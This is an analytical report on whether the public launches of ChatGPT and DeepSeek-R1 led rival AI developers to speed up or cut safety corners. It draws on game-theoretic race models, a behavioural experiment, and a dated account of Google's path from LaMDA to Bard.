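# How Competitors Reacted to ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1, and Whether One Release Speeds Up an AI Race

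## The two launches and the claim built on them

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025. People who describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race point to these two launches more often than to any others. They claim that each launch led competitors to release their own models sooner, and check them less carefully, than they otherwise would have. Most of these competitors are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

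The account matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model. If it is right, a company that releases a harmless model may still add to the danger from AI by causing its rivals to speed up. Otherwise, the rivals would have moved just as fast without the release, and holding the model back would have achieved little.

### ChatGPT

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI had offered such models since 2020, mainly to software developers through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). ChatGPT made one available for free in a chat window on a public website. OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview" in its launch post and said it wanted users' feedback. The underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 family and had finished training in early 2022.

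To turn that model into a chatbot, OpenAI had people write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. OpenAI used the second model's scores to train the chatbot to give replies that people preferred. It had trained its January 2022 model, InstructGPT, in nearly the same way.

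The people who built ChatGPT did not see it as an advance in capability. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said there was little difference between the models on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was easier to use. Two days before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, for developers, and VentureBeat covered the two together.

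Expectations inside OpenAI were low. A report that the programmer Willison (2023) quotes on his blog describes a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people signed up in five days, according to the company's president, Greg Brockman (Fortune, 2022). Figures for the next two months conflict. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported that the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, the number most people remember. UBS took its data from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from outside. The New York Times reported more than 30 million users, citing two people who knew the internal numbers. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers the lower figure much more reliable because Similarweb relies partly on data from browser extensions.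 That seems right, and the evidence supports nothing more precise than "tens of millions".

The lower figure comes from a column by Kevin Roose of 3 February 2023, which Picciano (2023) reprints in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. The column is one of the earliest statements of the claim. It also reports that OpenAI had nearly finished a stronger model, GPT-4, and planned to release it early in 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, however, executives told staff to release a chatbot built on an older model within two weeks. Roose's sources said some executives worried that a rival would upstage them by launching a chatbot first. If the sources were right, the launch that supposedly began the race was already a reaction to competitors, or at least to worries about them.

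### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI already sold one, called o1. DeepSeek (2025) claimed in its launch post that R1 performed on a par with o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the scores the companies published at the time and finds that R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning.

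Besides having a far lower list price, R1 was more open than o1. Anyone could download its weights (the trained parameters) and run the model. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and let customers train other models on R1's output. It also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. However, it did not release its training data, as Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*.

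The other difference was a published method. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out a recipe that starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model from the month before. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A simple program scores them, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against test cases, and adds a reward for the right format. Each answer then receives an "advantage", which measures how far it stands above or below the others in its group:

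advantage = (score of this answer − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to write out an example solution.

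With this recipe alone, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore made R1 by adding several thousand readable examples, more conventional training, and a further round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Competitors could examine R1 directly and repeat much of the work, whereas they could study ChatGPT only from outside.

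Public figures for R1 need some care because they count downloads, not users, and because DeepSeek's phone app was older than R1. According to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025), the app had come out about two weeks before 24 January and had passed a million downloads by that date. It reached first place in Apple's App Store on 26 January. Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* estimates 16 million downloads in the app's first 18 days, so most of them must have come in the week after R1. By September 2025, developers had also downloaded R1's weights 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

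### The claim as a chain

The statement "ChatGPT started an arms race" combines four claims: that rivals learned of the release, that they changed their plans in response, that the new plans altered pace or caution, and that this effect outlasted the episode. *Pace* here means how soon developers train and release models, and how fast the models' capabilities grow. *Caution* means how much testing, review and safeguarding a developer requires before it releases a model. The statement is true only if all four claims are, and any one of them can be false even when the others are true.

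A release affects rival companies when their leaders learn something from it. Google can have learned little about the technology from ChatGPT. It was already testing its own conversational model, LaMDA, and its sister company DeepMind had built a chatbot, Sparrow, and decided not to release it on safety grounds, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time. But neither Google nor OpenAI knew how many people wanted a chatbot until ChatGPT launched. From R1, rivals learned about cost and method instead. They learn none of these things from most launches. For example, text-davinci-003 used much the same technology as ChatGPT, but the public hardly noticed it.

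Rivals can also notice a release without changing their plans. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT, but an internal alarm changes a company's plans only if someone then moves a date, a budget or a team. The fact that one launch followed another is weak evidence of such a change. Mercer and colleagues, writing in early February 2025, state that OpenAI deployed its o3-mini model on 31 January "in response" to R1, which had come out eleven days earlier. That is a short time to prepare a model for release, and the launch may have been scheduled months before. They are more careful about Deep Research, which OpenAI released on 2 February, writing that it was too early to tell whether R1 had rushed the release.

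Some changes of plan affect neither pace nor caution. A company may cut a price, rename a product or merge two departments and still train its next model on the same schedule. Either pace or caution can also change without the other. A developer that doubles its testing staff can launch earlier without dropping any checks, while another may drop a check and still launch on the planned day.

ChatGPT's release shows that caution is hard to measure. Heaven found that OpenAI kept the standard it had set for earlier models and added some red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders try to make a model misbehave. By the definition above, OpenAI's caution did not fall, but it was now applying the same standard to a product that tens of millions of people were about to use.

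### Early once, or early from then on

Every link in the chain involves a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the release in question. Without the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November, OpenAI's chatbots would have arrived with GPT-4 a few months later, if the company had kept to the plan that Roose describes. The November launch can therefore have sped things up by only those few months, unless it set off a longer acceleration.

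Some people go further and argue that a developer adds little risk because others would soon have done the same (the *replaceability argument*). The counterfactual also has to include the *baseline trend*, the rate at which prices, investment or capabilities were already changing before the release. For example, a price that had been halving every year would have kept falling even if DeepSeek had not released R1.

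The last step in the argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of speed-up. A *pull-forward* is a launch that happens earlier than planned without changing what follows. A *lasting acceleration* makes later models arrive sooner too, for example through more money or computing power. Suppose a developer plans one new model each September, and a rival surprises it with a popular release on 1 March 2031.

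| | Without the rival's release | Pull-forward | Lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 September 2031 | 1 June 2031 | 1 June 2031 |
| Second model | 1 September 2032 | 1 September 2032 | 1 March 2032 |
| Third model | 1 September 2033 | 1 September 2033 | 1 December 2032 |

In June 2031 nobody could tell the two reactions apart, because the first model comes out three months early in both. They differ from 2032 onward. In the pull-forward case, the developer returns to its old schedule, and the public has had one model for an extra three months. In the last column, the developer has raised more money and now needs nine months per model instead of twelve, so its lead over the old schedule grows from three months to six and then nine. In an intermediate case, every later model also arrives three months early, but the lead never grows. This is still lasting acceleration,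 though much milder.

A hurried launch can even delay the next model if it takes engineers away from working on it. Researchers also can't observe what would have happened without the rival's release, so they have to reconstruct it from plans, leaks and trends.

### What a single case can show

Two episodes are too few for statistical analysis. Political scientists, who often have to explain a single war or revolution, use a method called process tracing. They follow the steps between a supposed cause and its effect, and at each step ask what evidence should exist if the explanation is true and what should exist if it is false. Stephen Van Evera proposed a set of tests for such evidence, which Andrew Bennett and David Collier developed further. This report mainly uses two of those tests.

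An explanation fails Van Evera's "hoop test" if it lacks a *necessary sign*, evidence that must be present if the release caused the reaction. Roose mentioned in February 2023 that the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March. If ChatGPT was the reason for that date, Baidu must have chosen it after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. An October schedule that already listed March would disprove the claim. A December schedule would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't prove it, because Baidu could have chosen the date then for other reasons.

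The "smoking-gun test" looks for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the release caused the reaction. Soon after R1 came out, Hugging Face started Open R1, a project to rebuild DeepSeek's whole training process in public. It is hard to see how that project could exist without R1, so the release did change what Hugging Face's engineers worked on. Open R1 is not evidence either way on whether R1 led anyone to release their next model sooner.

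To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an investigator initially gives the causal claim a 50% chance. A necessary sign might turn up 95% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Finding it raises the chance only to 61%, but looking properly and not finding it lowers the chance to 11%. A distinctive sign might turn up 30% of the time if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. Finding it raises the chance to 94%, but not finding it lowers the chance only to 42%, because most reactions leave no such trace in public. A convenient date is a necessary sign and a memo is a distinctive one, so neither finding the date nor failing to find the memo should change the investigator's estimate much.

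### Three hazards

Much of the evidence about why companies acted comes from the people who ran them, who have reasons to describe their motives flatteringly. OpenAI said it launched ChatGPT to get feedback from users. Roose's sources confirm that motive and add the fear of being upstaged, which a company is unlikely to mention in a launch post. But those sources were anonymous current and former employees, who may have had grudges. Executives at rival companies who launched early will prefer to say that the product was ready, and those who dropped a safety check may prefer to blame the competition. Dated plans and budgets deserve more weight than any of these accounts.

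Launches that drew no reaction are also easy to forget. Before ChatGPT, Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, which flopped, and a language model, Galactica, which it took down after three days. Because of these failures, some OpenAI employees expected ChatGPT to fail too. Anyone who studies only the launches that rivals reacted to will conclude that launches cause reactions, so a fair estimate of a release's effect on competitors has to include the dozens that drew no reaction.

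The worst difficulty, at least for R1, is that several other events happened in the same weeks. Mercer and colleagues list some of them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. That model had comparable reasoning scores and also relied on reinforcement learning. ByteDance released a cheap general model on 22 January. Donald Trump's inauguration and the announcement of Stargate, a vast American data-centre project, came at almost the same time.

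The cost figure that made R1 famous, about $5.6 million, was DeepSeek's own estimate for training V3, the base model. DeepSeek had published it in December, and it excluded earlier research and experiments. The cost of the reasoning stage, $294,000, became public only in September 2025. Share prices, especially Nvidia's, fell between 24 and 27 January, several days after R1's release. By then, download figures and outside analyses had begun to circulate, and companies were reporting their earnings. Taboga therefore describes the falls without estimating how much of them R1 caused.

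## How a rival's launch can change a developer's incentives

A rival's leaders may learn from a launch that customers want a product, that a method works, or how far ahead the other company is. A launch can also affect the rival directly, by threatening its revenue, staff and funding, or by making it less embarrassing to release something similar. These five effects often occur together, but they can lead to different reactions, and some can slow a developer down.

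### News about customers and methods

ChatGPT's launch mainly revealed demand for public chatbots, which raised the revenue that any company building one could expect. It then made sense for companies to move engineers and money from other projects to a chatbot.

A rival's launch can reveal demand without making the next model arrive sooner. Developers use the same chips to serve customers and train models, so a popular product takes computing power away from research. Demand speeds up research only later, if revenue (or investors' hope of it) pays for more chips than customers use. Evidence of demand also changes nothing for a company that already knew about it or has nothing to sell.

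When a developer has not tried an approach, a rival's success with it removes much of the doubt about whether it works, even if the rival publishes nothing. OpenAI's o1 had already done this for reasoning models. DeepSeek then published a training recipe with R1, so other developers did not have to find their own. Economists who study research races expect this kind of spillover. According to the literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), an intermediate success that a firm discloses generally benefits both the firm and its opponent.

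A published method should matter most to developers that lack one of their own, and least to a company like OpenAI that already sells a product that uses one. It is also of little use to developers without the chips, data and staff to repeat the work. The time it saves may be a one-time gain. Later models keep that head start, but the method itself does not increase it.

### News of how close a rival is

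A developer that learns where its rivals stand may take more risk or less. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice, which later work on AI races often takes as its starting point. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

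score = *c* − *s*

and the highest score wins, so every precaution costs a team some of its speed. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. It depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2:

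- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose total safety and there is no risk of disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets *s* = *c* ÷ 2.
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team wins with a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

A launch can represent the moment when private information becomes public. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. Before the launch, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. After the launch, it knows that its rival could score 1.2 by dropping every precaution. To match that score, the stronger team must cut its safety level to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70%. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6, the launch lowers the risk, because the leader takes every precaution once it learns that its rival cannot catch up.

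| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster risk while private | Disaster risk once public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

These formulas imply that publicity raises the risk whenever the weaker team has more than half the capability of the stronger one, as it does in half of all possible pairs. Average risk still rises, because a larger lead cannot make a leader more careful if it is already taking every precaution.

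In Armstrong's model, the more capable team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think that is unrealistic because luck plays a part in developing any new technology. Their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) includes a "decisiveness" setting for how reliably the more capable team wins. When decisiveness is low, no team cuts corners on safety, whether information is private or public. As decisiveness rises, private information is more dangerous at first, and public information becomes more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. The researchers also point out that leading AI developers regularly publish their capability results and still invest in safety, which Armstrong's model would not predict.

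Competition over chatbots has not been very decisive so far. Google launched its chatbot after OpenAI and is still among the leading developers. The two launches also revealed less than the model assumes. A rival who judged OpenAI by ChatGPT would have underestimated it, because GPT-4 was, by Roose's account, nearly finished. R1 fits the model better than ChatGPT does, because its scores showed American developers that a Chinese company was close to o1. The 70% in the example illustrates how badly publicity can turn out and is not a forecast for either episode.

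### Hidden progress and the chance to respond

Publicity can also make restraint easier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both firms may keep to the pace of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, because each expects that breaking away would lead the other to race.

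That threat depends on the other firm noticing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between the moment a firm has a capability internally and the moment it deploys it in public. During the lag, a firm can race unseen and build up a lead:

hidden lead = lag × (full speed − speed of safety research)

If safety research advances at half speed and the lag is six months, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it doesn't recover those three months.

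The lag affects whether firms can sustain pacing only when the risk of disaster is intermediate, and they can then sustain it if the lag is short enough. At low risk they can't sustain pacing however quickly they deploy, and at high risk they can sustain it at any lag, because a firm that raced would endanger its own profits. Racing is also possible at every lag. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related paper by the same two economists, firms that doubt their rivals' rationality may end up racing in every equilibrium.

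A prompt launch gives rivals a fairer chance to respond, but the response that keeps developers in check is itself a race. The argument also assumes that there is some restraint to protect. In November 2022, the closest example was Google and DeepMind's decision to hold back their chatbots, and no other company had promised to do the same. The heads of leading AI companies did not begin to call publicly for pacing AI development until September 2026.

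### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that companies calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The players could see each other's progress and last move. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

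The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The size of the risk made little difference. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that the 60% and 90% groups would differ, but they did not. Participants' appetite for gambles, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

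The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis done afterwards. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A second model allowed for some pairs playing more riskily throughout. In that model, among players who had last chosen Safe themselves, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect some pairs being more prone to risk than others.

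The effect in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 27% higher odds in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

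Other work suggests that being close to a rival matters more than being behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory patent race in which tied players made the most effort. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a theoretical model of states in which a laggard with low capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

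The experiment was very different from a company's decision-making. The stakes were a few pounds, the risk fell only on the winner, and each game lasted about ten rounds. Every participant faced a rival under the same rules, so Fernández Domingos and Han can't tell how people would have played without a rival, or how a surprise launch would have changed their play. The experiment tentatively suggests that some people take a risk when they see a rival take one.

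### Revenue, staff and funding

A rival's launch can hurt a company even if it reveals nothing new. Customers sign up elsewhere and may stay there, engineers prefer to work for the apparent winner, and investors prefer to fund it. The company then loses more by waiting than it did before the launch. The threat is weaker where customers can easily switch back, and it hardly exists for a company that sells something else.

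Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a contest of this kind could speed up development. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A developer that uses more reaches that final stage sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

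Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*. A developer will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by more than a certain amount:

hurdle = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, and nearly all of it comes from the contest. If a common rule set the same speed for all developers, they would take the whole danger into account, and none could gain on the others. The hurdle would then be *r*, or 0.25% a month.

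In Gan's model, three racing developers get through the period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the three developers would race at that speed. The model's useful result is the gap between racing and following the rule, which depends heavily on the assumed danger. The rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points if racing carries a 75% risk, but by 21 points if racing carries a 25% risk.

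If one developer alone cuts its research to the level that the rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, because they are still competing with each other. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Accord does not slow the race in this model, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

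The argument about ChatGPT and R1 concerns the reverse case, in which one developer speeds up. In Gan's formulas, rivals may respond to a small acceleration by speeding up or slowing down. A rival whose chance of winning has dropped has less to lose in a catastrophe, which favours speed, but each month it gains now adds less to its chances. With three developers, the other two speed up only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer has without it. At exactly three times, which is Gan's main case, they don't respond, and with a smaller prize they slow down. With two developers, the other always speeds up. One company's acceleration therefore doesn't necessarily spread, even in a model in which competition causes most of the speed.

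A launch that reveals a new competitor is a bigger change. The same period lasts 27.7 months with two developers, 18 with three and 14.6 with four. R1 arguably revealed such a competitor, since American companies now had to take DeepSeek seriously. However, these figures assume that a fixed amount of danger is divided among the developers, however many there are. If each newcomer adds its own danger, developers may spend less on research as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

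### Whether R1 resembled full sharing

Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every developer to publish every finding immediately. All developers then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Each developer's research also moves everyone forward, so each one weighs the full danger. They slow to the speed the common rule would set, without anyone imposing it.

The slowdown requires every developer to publish. DeepSeek published R1's weights and training recipe, but OpenAI and Google could add the method to their own private research and go on competing. DeepSeek also published only after finishing the work, and it kept its training data private. Gan lists delays, private research, and the spread of findings to foreign rivals among the ways real releases fall short of the ideal, though with R1 the foreign rival was the one publishing.

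R1's release is therefore unlikely to have slowed anyone down. One-way sharing helps trailing developers catch up, and in Armstrong's model close races are more dangerous. Full sharing would help most when the rewards for winning are very large, but *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that such rewards discourage firms from disclosing their breakthroughs.

### What an early release earns

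There is some direct evidence that developers benefit from releasing early. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) studied 66,935 models on Hugging Face that developers had made by adapting someone else's open model. Each month of delay after the original model's release was associated with roughly 3% fewer "likes". Having twice as many competing versions in the same week was associated with roughly 5% fewer.

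Liu and colleagues measure quality by likes, so they can't tell whether hurried models were worse or less safe. Later models also had less time to collect likes before the researchers counted them in February 2026. The study is at most evidence that developers are rewarded for speed. For evidence that hurrying lowers quality, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein on structural biology, where quality can be checked objectively. In that field, the most promising projects attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster and less well.

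### The reputational cost of going second

The first company to release a flawed product takes most of the criticism. If the public tolerates the flaws, a second company can expect less criticism for a similar product. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said of ChatGPT's launch that he "knew the window had shifted", NDTV reported.

This channel works only for a company that has been holding back a product, because it brings that product's release forward. Once the product is out, the channel has no further effect. It can also fail for a large, familiar company, because the public holds such a company to a higher standard than a start-up. A launch that goes badly should have the opposite effect, as when Meta's failure with Galactica gave other companies more reason to wait.

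### Which reactions would point to which channel

| Channel | Reaction to look for | Evidence against it | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers want the product | New teams and budgets for a similar product, then orders for chips | Plans and budgets of the same size from before the launch | Lasting, if revenue pays for extra computing power |
| A method works | Copies of the recipe, mainly from developers that lacked one | No change in methods among developers that lacked one | A one-off saving that later models keep |
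| A rival is close | Shorter testing or earlier launches by developers near the front | Equally strong reactions from developers far behind | Mainly on caution, for as long as the race stays close |
| Revenue, staff and funding are at risk | Price cuts, higher pay and new fundraising by companies selling the same thing | Equally strong reactions from companies with nothing to lose | Lasting, if the new money goes into training |
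| Going second costs less | Release of a finished product that the company had held back | No such product, or a harsh public reaction to the first launch | None, apart from the pull-forward |

An early launch fits nearly every row of the table, so its date alone can't identify the channel. Which companies reacted is more informative. If R1 changed incentives by revealing a method, developers without a reasoning model should have reacted most, whereas if it threatened revenue, OpenAI should have reacted, because it was already selling a reasoning model. For ChatGPT, the useful evidence is what Google released. A chatbot that Google had already finished would point to reputation, and one that it had to build with new staff and money would point to demand.

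## Google's launch schedule after ChatGPT

Google had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but only a few people outside the company could use it. Sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google opened a chatbot called Bard to the public. ChatGPT was more likely to change Google's schedule than any other competitor's, because Google had the researchers and chips to respond and earned most of its money from a search engine that chatbots might partly replace.

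The table lists the main events up to the end of 2023. The last column gives the basis for each entry, because some of the information comes from documents and some from anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public launch |
| Before 14 December | A panel of Google executives reviews AI products planned for May | Internal slides |
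| December | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, meet executives about AI | Two unnamed people; the chief executive later confirmed some meetings |
| By 21 December | Google moves teams to AI products under a "code red" | A memo and a recording for the moves; the chief executive denies issuing a code red |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and gives it to testers | Public announcement |
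| 7 February | Microsoft presents a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot | Public event |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public | Public launch |
| 20 April | Google merges its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind | Public announcement; reasons from later interviews |
| December | Google launches its Gemini models | Public launch |

### The chatbot Google already had

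Google's earlier chatbot ran on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which the company had trained to hold conversations. Google wanted LaMDA partly for its voice assistant, whose older technology had reached its limits. In March 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recalled on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that he and his son had talked to LaMDA at home about two years earlier, while it played the planet Pluto. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (podiumvc, 2023) reprints the transcript.

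In 2022 Google presented AI Test Kitchen, an app that let outsiders try a restricted version of LaMDA. Pichai has since given several reasons for not going further. In April 2026 he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that Google did not yet have a version fully trained with human feedback. He said the version he saw was too toxic to release, and that Google's long concern with search quality may also have led it to set a higher bar. In October 2025 he had put more emphasis on Google's reputation. NDTV quotes him as saying that people would not have been "okay with Google putting out that product", and City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* gives reputational risk as his reason for caution.

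Pichai offered these explanations after ChatGPT had succeeded, when he had a strong incentive to present the delay as caution. The restricted app is better evidence because Google built it before the company had a delay to excuse. The app shows that Google was deliberately limiting access in 2022, but not whether it was more worried about its reputation or the model's quality. These worries overlap, since a toxic chatbot would have damaged Google's reputation. Either way, Google had the model but had not finished turning it into a public product.

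### The "code red"

The first reports of alarm at Google appeared on 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022), published that day, summarizes a New York Times report that Google's leadership had declared a "code red". An executive told the newspaper that responding to such chatbots was make or break for the company. Employees had raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting the week before.

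The Times attributed its account of the staff moves to an internal memo and an audio recording. The evidence for a "code red" is weaker. When the Hard Fork hosts asked Pichai about it, he laughed and denied having issued one, although he thought other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. In the same answer, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*, he confirmed that he was telling teams to move with urgency. The dispute is about who used the phrase, and nobody at Google has denied that the company changed people's work in December 2022.

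A second Times story, which Deccan Herald carried, followed on 20 January 2023. According to an internal slide presentation that its reporters had seen, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel that included Google's head of AI research and its chief legal officer, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to the slides and two unnamed people.

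The widely repeated figure of 20 products is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's effect than it seems. The slides listed an image generator, a green-screen feature for YouTube, a wallpaper maker for phones, a tool for viewing shoes in 3D and several programming aids. Few of these resemble a chatbot, and Google is unlikely to have conceived them all in two weeks. Many were probably already in development, which makes them part of the baseline trend.

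The list also includes a third version of AI Test Kitchen, the app in which Google had been offering its restricted chatbot, planned for the company's May conference. The Times did not mention a chatbot that anyone could use in its description of the slides, but Google opened one in March. The slides may have covered only some of Google's plans, and the Times may not have listed everything in them. But they are the closest thing to a dated schedule from before Bard, and they suggest that in mid-December Google was preparing another limited test.

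The story cited two people with knowledge of the meetings, rather than documents, for its account of the founders' involvement. They said that Page and Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, met executives several times in December, reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested chatbot features for search. Pichai later confirmed on Hard Fork that he had called the founders and that they had held a few meetings. He added that Brin had already been spending time with Google's engineers "for a while".

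Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, reports a talk in which Brin said that he had felt himself "spiraling" in retirement and started going to the office once it reopened after the pandemic. He did not give ChatGPT as the cause of his return. The December meetings still look like a response to ChatGPT, but Brin's long-term return may owe as much to boredom as to ChatGPT.

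Google did all this while cutting staff. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 layoffs on the day of the second Times story. Any extra effort on AI that winter came at least partly from other work inside the company, as one would expect if managers had changed their priorities rather than just hiring more people in every department.

### Bard arrives

Pichai announced Bard in a blog post on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft's Bing event. Fortune (2023) described it as the test launch of an experimental service that ran on LaMDA. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* says that Google "rushed" the announcement. Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023) reports that some staff complained that same week about a hurried announcement and blamed Pichai for it.

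Google also seems to have announced Bard before deciding what it was for. It first presented Bard largely as a service for search, but a month later, at a company-wide meeting on 2 March, the product lead, Jack Krawczyk, told employees that "Bard is not search". Elias (2023) reported for CNBC that executives were moving away from the original focus without naming specific uses.

The public got access to Bard less than three weeks later. Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). He told Hard Fork that Google had deliberately used one of its smaller models, a lightweight version of LaMDA, and compared Bard to a souped-up Honda Civic racing against more powerful cars. Google planned to switch Bard to its more capable PaLM models soon afterwards.

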